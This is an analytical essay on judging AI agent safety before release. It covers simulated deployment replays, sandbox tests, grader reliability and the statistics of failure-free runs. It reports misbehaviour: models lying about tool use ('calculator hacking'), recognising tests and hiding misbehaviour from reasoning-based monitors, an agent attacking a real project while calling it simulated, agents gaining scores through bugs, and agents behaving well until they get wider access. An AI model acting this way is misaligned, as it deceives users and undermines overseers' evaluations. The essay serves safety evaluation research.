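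A developer deciding on a release also wants to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's usual evidence is a set of "challenging prompts", which are past requests that made its models misbehave. They cover nine kinds of harmful content. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

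One category accounts for part of the gap. Three of the six changes that the challenging prompts missed concerned extremist content. Both the old and new models passed every prompt in that category, so the test showed no direction of change. Without extremism, simulation scores 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 of 10. With the smaller changes included, the scores are 20 of 27 and 16 of 27. Simulation still looks better, but by a smaller margin than 92% to 54%.

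### The forecast that nothing changes

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that simulation would beat this for GPT-5.4, and overall it did not. They scored each forecast by

Score = −[r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate and r is the real one. Lower is better, and the score punishes a forecast most heavily when it is far too low. Simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours but a slightly worse average. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

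| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The average depends heavily on the most common behaviours. Simulation would have been ahead if fabricated facts were excluded, and much further behind if lying about tools, where it did best, were excluded. With 20 behaviours and one release, the result is close to a draw.

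Simulation had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 steadier ones. OpenAI reasonably emphasises the first group, because developers most need to know about large changes. However, a developer finds out which behaviours belong to that group only after the release.

Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts in March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 was already in use, and registered a new set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The team made the new forecasts without knowing the outcome, but after the release. OpenAI's announcement calls them "pre-registered" without mentioning that they came after the release. After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes that had favoured simulation. One was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated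 facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. The paper gives the results for all three stages, and simulation did not beat the no-change forecast by a statistically significant margin in any of them.

### A behaviour 21 times as common as forecast

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. The forecast implied that the behaviour would become about six times rarer than under GPT-5.2, when it actually became about three times more common. If OpenAI had set a hypothetical limit of 10 cases per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would have passed in simulation and then exceeded the limit in real use.

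Sampling error doesn't explain this. If the forecast drew on about 200,000 conversations, it rested on only about three cases, but even with so few, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 4.4 per 100,000.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own users instead of GPT-5.2's. Write F for the original forecast, S for the rate in this second simulation and R for the real rate. Then

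R/F = (R/S) × (S/F)

R/S compares the same model on the same kind of conversations in real use and in simulation. Any difference is the environment error, which comes from the simulated environment, for example from a browser tool that works differently. S/F measures the prefix error by comparing two simulations that differ only in whose conversations they start from. The two errors can cancel, which would make a forecast right by accident.

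For GPT-5.4, the prefix error was never much more than a factor of 2.5. R/F for calculator hacking is about 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was in software that generated replies differently from the live ChatGPT system, and they say they have since fixed it. Their explanation is consistent with the large error for calculator hacking, which can occur only when the model uses a tool.

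It is also fairly good news for the method, because engineers can repair a simulated environment but can't stop users' behavior from changing from month to month. A developer can look for environment errors in advance by replaying the current model's conversations and comparing the results with its known record. A close match would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the next model may use tools in ways the current one doesn't.

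The prefix error may shrink if researchers use newer conversations. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, but ChatGPT's instructions also changed during the same period, which makes this hard to interpret.

Calculator hacking is also the best example of the method discovering a new misbehaviour. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found it when they later ran their audit on a simulated release of that model. They know of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT over the period. Finding one fairly common behaviour in hindsight is weak evidence that the audit would find the next new one.

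### Whether a replay looks like a test

Replaying real conversations removes most of the cues that reveal a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of conventional test. Many of the conventional tests had obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mislabelled came mostly from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

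In this comparison, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations. A new model instead sees earlier answers written by a different model, which might look odd to it. Real use also contains surprises that make models suspicious, such as tools that return errors and files that change unexpectedly. One commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives these examples and says both occur in real and simulated traffic.

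A conventional test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and lowered it if the purpose was wrong. Much of the gap may therefore come from models guessing the purpose wrongly, a problem that replayed conversations largely avoid.

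### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replay is harder for an agent that edits files and calls other systems, because its next step depends on what those systems return. Rebuilding every system as it was on the day is rarely feasible. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model write the tools' replies, as ToolEmu did, but gave it four aids from the records of real work:

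- **The original session.** If the new agent runs a command that the old one ran, the simulator can return the recorded result, including any failure.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run commands on a copy in an isolated container and report what actually happens.
- **A database of past tool calls and replies**, which shows what a given tool's output normally looks like.
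- **Read-only access to network services**, so that the simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave a judge model the opening of each session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, the judge chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

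A judge's failure to tell simulated responses from real ones is weaker evidence for a simulator than a correct forecast. If a real server refuses one request in 50 and the simulated server never refuses, a judge who sees one pair at a time will usually notice nothing wrong. But Williams and colleagues point out that unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave, so a simulator that leaves them out could forecast far too little misbehavior. Williams and colleagues had also spent eight rounds improving the simulator's instructions against this judge, though they improved the judge's instructions too.

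A better check is whether simulated agents misbehave as often as real ones. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex sessions, it misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI). This is the easiest case, because the same model tends to issue the same commands, and the simulator has the recorded answers to those. The harder case is a new model that issues different commands. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper doesn't compare that forecast with how GPT-5.5 later behaved.

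### GPT-6 Astra in 54,218 replayed tasks

OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks in which Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each completed the final turn. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra's count was 53% lower, though sampling error alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

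Two other findings in the same document make the fall harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI gives less weight to the 0.76% figure because several models had produced those sessions, and it prefers the judge test, in which the simulated version passed for the real one 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't rule out suspicion that Astra didn't put into words.

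The more serious problem is that the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severe cases but only 40% of Astra's. The true numbers would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and the improvement would almost vanish. The real difference in detection rates is probably smaller for severe cases, because an action like deleting data is visible without the reasoning. Evidence of concealed doubts or false reports of success is often only in the reasoning, so a fall in flags for these is much weaker evidence of better behaviour.

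The replay compared two models in the same simulator. OpenAI presents it as an additional signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for outside users. *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) still lists deployment simulation among OpenAI's methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

### What old conversations leave out

Some failures are too rare for this method. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. A catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Researchers could oversample dangerous situations and correct for it, but Williams and colleagues have not yet done so.

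Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a more capable model. People don't give week-long projects to a model that loses track after an hour, so the records contain no such projects to replay. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited use inside the company. Existing tests had not captured these failures, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and added monitoring. The GPT-5 models that Williams and colleagues studied were similar enough that one model's conversations resembled the next one's. Prefix errors were small for those models but may be larger after a bigger jump in ability.

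### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outsiders can't repeat these forecasts because only the company that runs a chatbot has its records. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its makers had offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Forecasts made by replaying 100,000 of these conversations with newer models were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent records. They also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

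Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat's rates and the real rates. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rates. This is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to decide whether a model meets a particular limit.

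WildChat is least useful for predicting how agents behave. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. For the six behaviours most closely tied to tools and longer tasks, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. In the same post, they report an average error of only 3.6 for all eight forms of misalignment, so they must have averaged the errors differently for the two figures, and a few very large errors probably account for much of the 37-fold difference. Outsiders usually have to grade without seeing the models' reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6 to 4.0, but made predictions about concealed uncertainty roughly three times worse.

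Public data also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat requests with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. The agreement is surprising because Petri uses staged frauds and shutdowns, while WildChat is mostly short, ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conduct may predict conduct in extreme situations, or that everyday faults such as giving in too easily may account for much of Petri's overall score, but they don't know which explanation is right. If the second is right, the agreement is little evidence that either method measures how a model behaves when the stakes are high.

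## What would justify trusting an agent test environment

Here are the nine cases side by side, under the titles of their sections:

| Section | Source of the simulator's rules | Contact with reality | Declared envelope | Is the judge independent of the judged? | Later checks | Cost of a false clearance | Can the subject react to the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How chip design came to rely on simulators | Circuit laws and measured transistors | Constant, from test structures on wafers | Yes | Mostly: the foundry supplies the models | Finished silicon | A respin | No |
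| How telecom uses shared channel models | Statistics from measured places | Occasional measurement campaigns | Yes | Partly: rival companies agree on the model | Radio tests, site surveys | A weaker standard or poor coverage | No |
| Reference calculations in chemistry | Approximations to quantum mechanics | Sparse, often indirect | Informal | Partly: some methods make different approximations | Synthesis and measurement | Wasted laboratory work | No |
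| The diabetes simulator accepted in place of animal tests | Equations fitted to 204 people | Some clinical data | Yes: single meals | Partly: FDA reviewed the developers' own simulator | Supervised human trials | Injury or death | No |
| Why driving and robotics demand real-world evidence | Physics or recorded driving | Track tests, matched rooms | Required of vehicle makers | Partly: makers test, authorities can check | Road trials, monitoring | Injury or death | Not knowingly, but it can exploit faults |
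| Smart-home agents tested in simulation and then by camera | Simple equations | Paired trials with real lamps | Yes | Yes: a separate camera | Few | Trivial for lamps, serious for heaters | Possibly |
| Software sandboxes and cyber ranges for AI agents | Real software in artificial surroundings | Real execution, few comparisons with real sites | Partial | Varies: some agents could reach the answers | Code review, monitoring | A faulty patch or a missed ability to attack | Yes |
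| Safety audits in which a language model plays the world | A language model's improvisation | Comparison with real transcripts | Rarely | Weakly: models judge models | Monitoring | A missed dangerous tendency | Yes |
| Forecasts from simulated deployment checked against real use | Old conversations, some simulated tools | Real rates after release | Yes | Partly: one OpenAI model grades another | The same grader on real traffic | Misbehaviour on a large scale | Yes, but with few cues |

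Chip designers have the best grounds for trusting their simulators, because foundries keep comparing predictions with manufactured chips. The FDA had much less evidence of that kind when it accepted the diabetes simulator, but hospital staff could catch a mistake before it did much harm. Every well-founded acceptance in the table has repeated comparison with real results, a way to catch mistakes before they do much harm, or both. Each also has a declared envelope that defines which comparisons count. Basing a simulator on physical law seems to matter less than one might expect, since coupled cluster and Monte Carlo both start from the Schrödinger equation and still gave conflicting results for large molecules.

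In other cases, people accept a simulator mainly because everyone in the field uses it. Telecom channel models, CCSD(T) for large molecules and SWE-bench Verified have all been accepted partly for this reason. The usual signs are that users compare their results with each other instead of with outcomes, and that nobody publishes a false clearance rate. A convention can still be useful, since companies that want to rank proposals need a common measure, but it is a mistake to treat the agreed verdict as a prediction.

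### Five premises behind a sandbox pass

Suppose a company has built an agent that tidies customers' cloud storage, and it worries that the agent will delete files without permission. It runs 240 tasks in a sandbox and finds no such deletion. To conclude that the agent will rarely do this to customers, the company needs five premises:

1. The tasks represent what customers will ask for.
2. The sandbox responds as the real storage service would.
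3. The grader detects unauthorised deletions.
4. The agent behaves in the sandbox as it would outside.
5. The future resembles the period in which the company checked all this.

Singh and colleagues propose a standard wording for sandbox claims that separates the test result from the conclusion about deployment. Testers state which property held, in which scenarios they tested it, and which assumptions connect that result to real use. A critic can then dispute a particular assumption instead of the test as a whole.

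Representative tasks matter even for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert reliability measured in one environment into a figure for another. The best evidence is a random sample of real requests. With such a sample, as Williams and colleagues note, coverage is largely a matter of having enough cases and a sensitive enough audit. A company with a new kind of product has no records to sample, so it would have to collect some in a small supervised trial.

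The company can check the sandbox's responses by sending the same commands to the sandbox and to a real account full of dummy files, then comparing the replies. It should also trigger rare cases, such as an expired permission or a deletion that stops halfway. Approval from a language model or agreement with a second simulator is much weaker evidence.

The company can test the grader by planting unauthorised deletions in the records and counting how many it catches. If it catches half, the highest deletion rate compatible with 240 unflagged tasks is twice what it would be with a perfect grader. Littlewood and Strigini observe in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011) that fast computers have made very long simulated tests practical. The doubt is therefore now about whether the test harness and the oracle can be trusted.

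The premise about the agent's behaviour is the hardest to support, because running more sandbox tasks doesn't help. If an agent deletes files only when it believes the customer is real, a million sandbox runs will look as clean as 240. The evidence has to come from real use. The company could give the agent matched tasks in ordinary accounts, with backups, and compare its behaviour in the two settings. Suppressing the internal patterns associated with suspecting a test, and checking whether the agent then acts differently, would provide some further evidence. The agent's own statements are weak evidence, since Mythos 5 attacked a real project while saying that the project's maintainer was simulated.

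Finally, the company's own updates can invalidate an old result. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount, so the old program's failure-free record doesn't simply carry over to the repaired one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, gives the old record some weight, based on prior knowledge of how the failure rates before and after a change are related. For an agent, the company would also have to repeat some real comparisons whenever it changes the model, the harness or the storage service.

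Doubt about the premises can easily outweigh doubt from a small sample. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to account for it by assuming that the system fails whenever a premise is false. Suppose the company is 90% sure that all five premises hold, and that the risk of failure is 1% per task if they do. The risk to plan for is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9%. More sandbox runs can reduce only the 1%. A false premise doesn't make every task fail, so 10.9% is too pessimistic as a forecast, but it is a good reason to spend the next month working on the premises instead of doing more runs.

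### What a run without failures proves

If every task has the same independent probability p of failure, the chance of n tasks without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

95% upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call this the Rule of Three and note that the standard formula for confidence bounds breaks down when there are no failures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder addressed to surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. (The exact interval in the smart-home study is two-sided, so its upper limit is a little higher, at about 3.7/n.)

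For the storage agent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/240, or 1.25%. If customers give it 100,000 tasks a day, a test with no failures is compatible with up to 1,250 unauthorised deletions daily. To bound the rate at one in ten million, the company would need 30 million trials with no failures, or about 47 million with one failure. At ten minutes each, 30 million trials would take one machine about 570 years, but 10,000 machines could finish in three weeks. A large developer could run that many trials in simulation, but hardly in supervised real accounts.

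The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the agent deletes files only under certain permission settings, so it always deletes them at some companies and never at others. If all 240 trials use a copy of one company's system, they count as only one independent trial. Ten trials at each of 24 companies count as 24, and the upper bound on the share of companies affected is 11.7%. Lowering that bound to 1.25% would require one trial at each of 240 randomly chosen companies. Most real faults depend partly on the environment and partly on the task, so the right figure usually lies between these extremes.

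Failures can also come in runs, for example when an agent leaves behind a damaged file that spoils the next task. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this by treating as unknown both the probability that a given execution fails and the probability that an execution fails if the previous one did. Resetting the sandbox after every task removes dependence caused by what earlier tasks leave behind, but not dependence caused by using one company's settings throughout.

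### Correcting many simulated results with a few real ones

A biased simulator can still help to estimate a rate if testers measure its bias. In prediction-powered inference, they run a small random sample of tasks both in simulation and in reality, and many more in simulation only. The estimate is

average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired tasks

Suppose the storage agent completes 84% of 10,000 sandbox tasks. On 200 other tasks, which the company runs in both settings, the invented results are:

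| | Completed in reality | Failed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Completed in the sandbox | 150 | 14 |
| Failed in the sandbox | 6 | 30 |

On these 200 tasks, the agent's success rate was 82% in the sandbox and 78% in reality, so the correction is −4 points and the estimate is 84 − 4 = 80%. Its 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 points for the 200 real results alone. Without the sandbox, the company would have needed about 340 real trials for the same precision.

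The gain depends on whether the simulator can predict which tasks will fail. SimuHome passed every lamp trial, so for observable effect the formula would give 100% − 17.5%, or 82.5%, which is the same figure the camera gave alone. A simulator that passes everything adds no information, however many times people run it.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) applied the method to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. The experiments used 60 paired trials at a time and hundreds of extra simulated ones. The method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% when simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, and by over 20% when the correlation was 0.59. In a third setting, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation gave no reduction. Even 50,000 simulated trials couldn't narrow the interval beyond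 a limit set by the paired trials. The guarantee also assumes that all the tasks come from the same distribution, but the extra simulated objects came from a different collection, filtered to resemble the real ones. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same correction with simulated copies of real robot scenes.

### Why the best score is too high

Developers usually try many versions of an agent and keep the one that scores best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the winner tends to perform worse than its score predicted, even if the errors in the scores average zero. The top candidate is likely to be good, but its score is also likely to contain an error in its favor.

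Suppose the true quality of 1,000 candidates follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the simulator adds an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.5. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25), or 1.118. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring candidate scores about 3.24 × 1.118 = 3.6. True quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in the scores, so that candidate's expected quality is 80% of its score, or about 2.9.

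Choosing by score still helped, because a random candidate would have averaged 0. But if a release requires a true quality of 3, this winner scores well above that in the simulator, yet there is about a 59% chance that its true quality is below 3.

A developer who knows the size of the errors can apply the 80% correction. If the errors come from luck in the choice of tasks, testing the winner on fresh tasks also works. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrites that scored better. When every choice used the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual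 estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Testing on fresh tasks in the same simulator can't remove the simulator's own errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model recommends a worthless option even though the model is accurate on average, its data come from random assignment, and the analysts check it on separate data. The search has settled on an option with hardly any data, where the model is badly wrong.

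Bugs make the problem much worse than the normal model allows. In that model, very large errors almost never occur, but an agent that exploits a bug can get a perfect score without doing the work. Suppose one candidate in 500 has found such a bug, its true quality is no better than average, and its score beats all the honest ones:

| Candidates tried | Winner's average true quality, normal errors only | Winner's average true quality, with the bug |
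|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

With 1,000 candidates, there is an 86% chance that at least one exploits the bug and wins. Beyond a few hundred candidates, searching more makes the chosen agent worse. Real searches may do even worse, because they often build new candidates from high scorers, which would spread the exploit.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports a similar contrast in a synthetic experiment that picked the best of up to 65,536 samples. True value kept rising with the number of samples when errors were normally distributed, but never rose significantly above zero when errors came from a distribution in which enormous values are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that some errors of the second kind can even make the measure negatively correlated with the goal. *Embedded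 Agency* (2019) distinguishes the optimizer's curse from "extremal" failures, in which behaviour changes sharply under stronger optimisation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate. An agent chosen by a long search therefore needs more than a statistical correction. Someone also has to read what the agent did and test it in an environment that the search never used.

### A graded rule

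How much evidence a sandbox needs depends on what people want to do with the verdict, as in the FDA's method for medical devices. These are reasonable minimums:

| Use | What suffices | What remains unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing agents | The same tasks, harness and budget; a locked grader; a few real results that confirm the order | That any of the agents is safe |
| Finding faults | One failure that a person has confirmed | That there are no other faults |
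| Estimating rates | Tasks sampled from real use; known grader errors; paired real trials in many environments | Rates far below 3/n |
| Clearing a high-stakes release | Everything needed for rates, judged against a limit set in advance; a limited real trial; protection that works if the verdict is wrong | Release on the strength of the sandbox alone |

Even when a few real results confirm the ranking of two agents, the comparison can mislead if only one of them recognises the test or has found a bug in it.

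Finding faults requires the least trust in a test environment, but the number of faults that testers have fixed poorly predicts how often the remaining ones will cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

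Zhan and colleagues end each audit with one of three decisions, which would suit agent tests too. They clear a verdict if the evidence supports it, abstain if the evidence isn't good enough to judge, and escalate the case if passes have failed in reality. The storage company should abstain for now. Its 240 clean runs are a fair reason to begin a small trial with backups, but it hasn't yet tested the premises a general release would depend on.

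### Failures too rare to test

None of this works for a catastrophe, because nobody can collect a sample of real catastrophes to correct the simulator with. Littlewood and Strigini made the classic version of this objection about software for aircraft, where a common requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derive

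Pr(no failure in the next t hours, given none in t₀ hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. For a 50% chance of 10⁹ more, the observer would need to have already seen 10⁹ hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years.

Other evidence is of limited help. If a developer's last eight products all met the requirement, the same kind of reasoning gives a 90% chance that the next one will, which is far too low. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all these sources would only slightly raise the level of reliability that people can demonstrate, and they still held that view in 2011. The 2020 study of autonomous vehicles also concludes that road testing alone can't show such reliability, and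 that the other evidence would have to justify very strong prior beliefs.

The objection is right about sandboxes, but a developer can do several things besides waiting for a catastrophe.

Incident data can show how often agents take the early steps towards a catastrophe. Suppose the storage agent could wipe a whole company's files only if it attempts a forbidden deletion and a separate monitor fails to block it. About 30,000 tasks with no attempted deletion would bound the probability of an attempt at one in 10,000, and 300 planted attempts, all blocked, would bound the probability of the monitor failing at one in 100. If the two are independent, the combined risk is below one in a million, and showing this takes about 30,300 trials instead of three million. But they may not be independent, because some inputs are hard for every program, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. A task strange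 enough to make the agent attempt the deletion may also cause the monitor to fail.

Developers can also measure a milder, more common failure as a proxy for a severe one, such as how often an agent deletes a single file without permission. This detects general carelessness, and developers can check the measured rate against real outcomes. But they have to assume that an agent's tendency to delete one file is linked to its tendency to delete all of a company's data. That assumption is least safe for an agent that might misbehave only when the opportunity is large.

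A staged release limits the damage while evidence accumulates. By the formula above, a developer who wants a 90% chance of no failure in the next stage should limit that stage to a ninth of the tasks completed so far. After 90,000 clean tasks, the next stage could include only 10,000 more. This approach is slow and suits reversible harms. It doesn't protect against a first failure that can't be reversed, or against an agent that behaves well until it has wider access.

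The strongest reply is to make sure safety doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour. If the agent has no permission to delete and can't reach the backups, the company doesn't need to know the agent's deletion rate to one in ten million. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidance for nuclear plants under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so other protection had to provide any further reliability the plant needed. Engineers still have to check such barriers, since a configuration error has already connected supposedly isolated agents to the internet. But a permission setting is easier to check than an agent, because it is far simpler and works the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

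If the remaining risk is too high, Littlewood and Strigini see three options: deploying with limited confidence, not deploying, or setting a less demanding requirement at first. They want the last option treated openly as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, so that nobody has to claim more than the technical evidence can prove.
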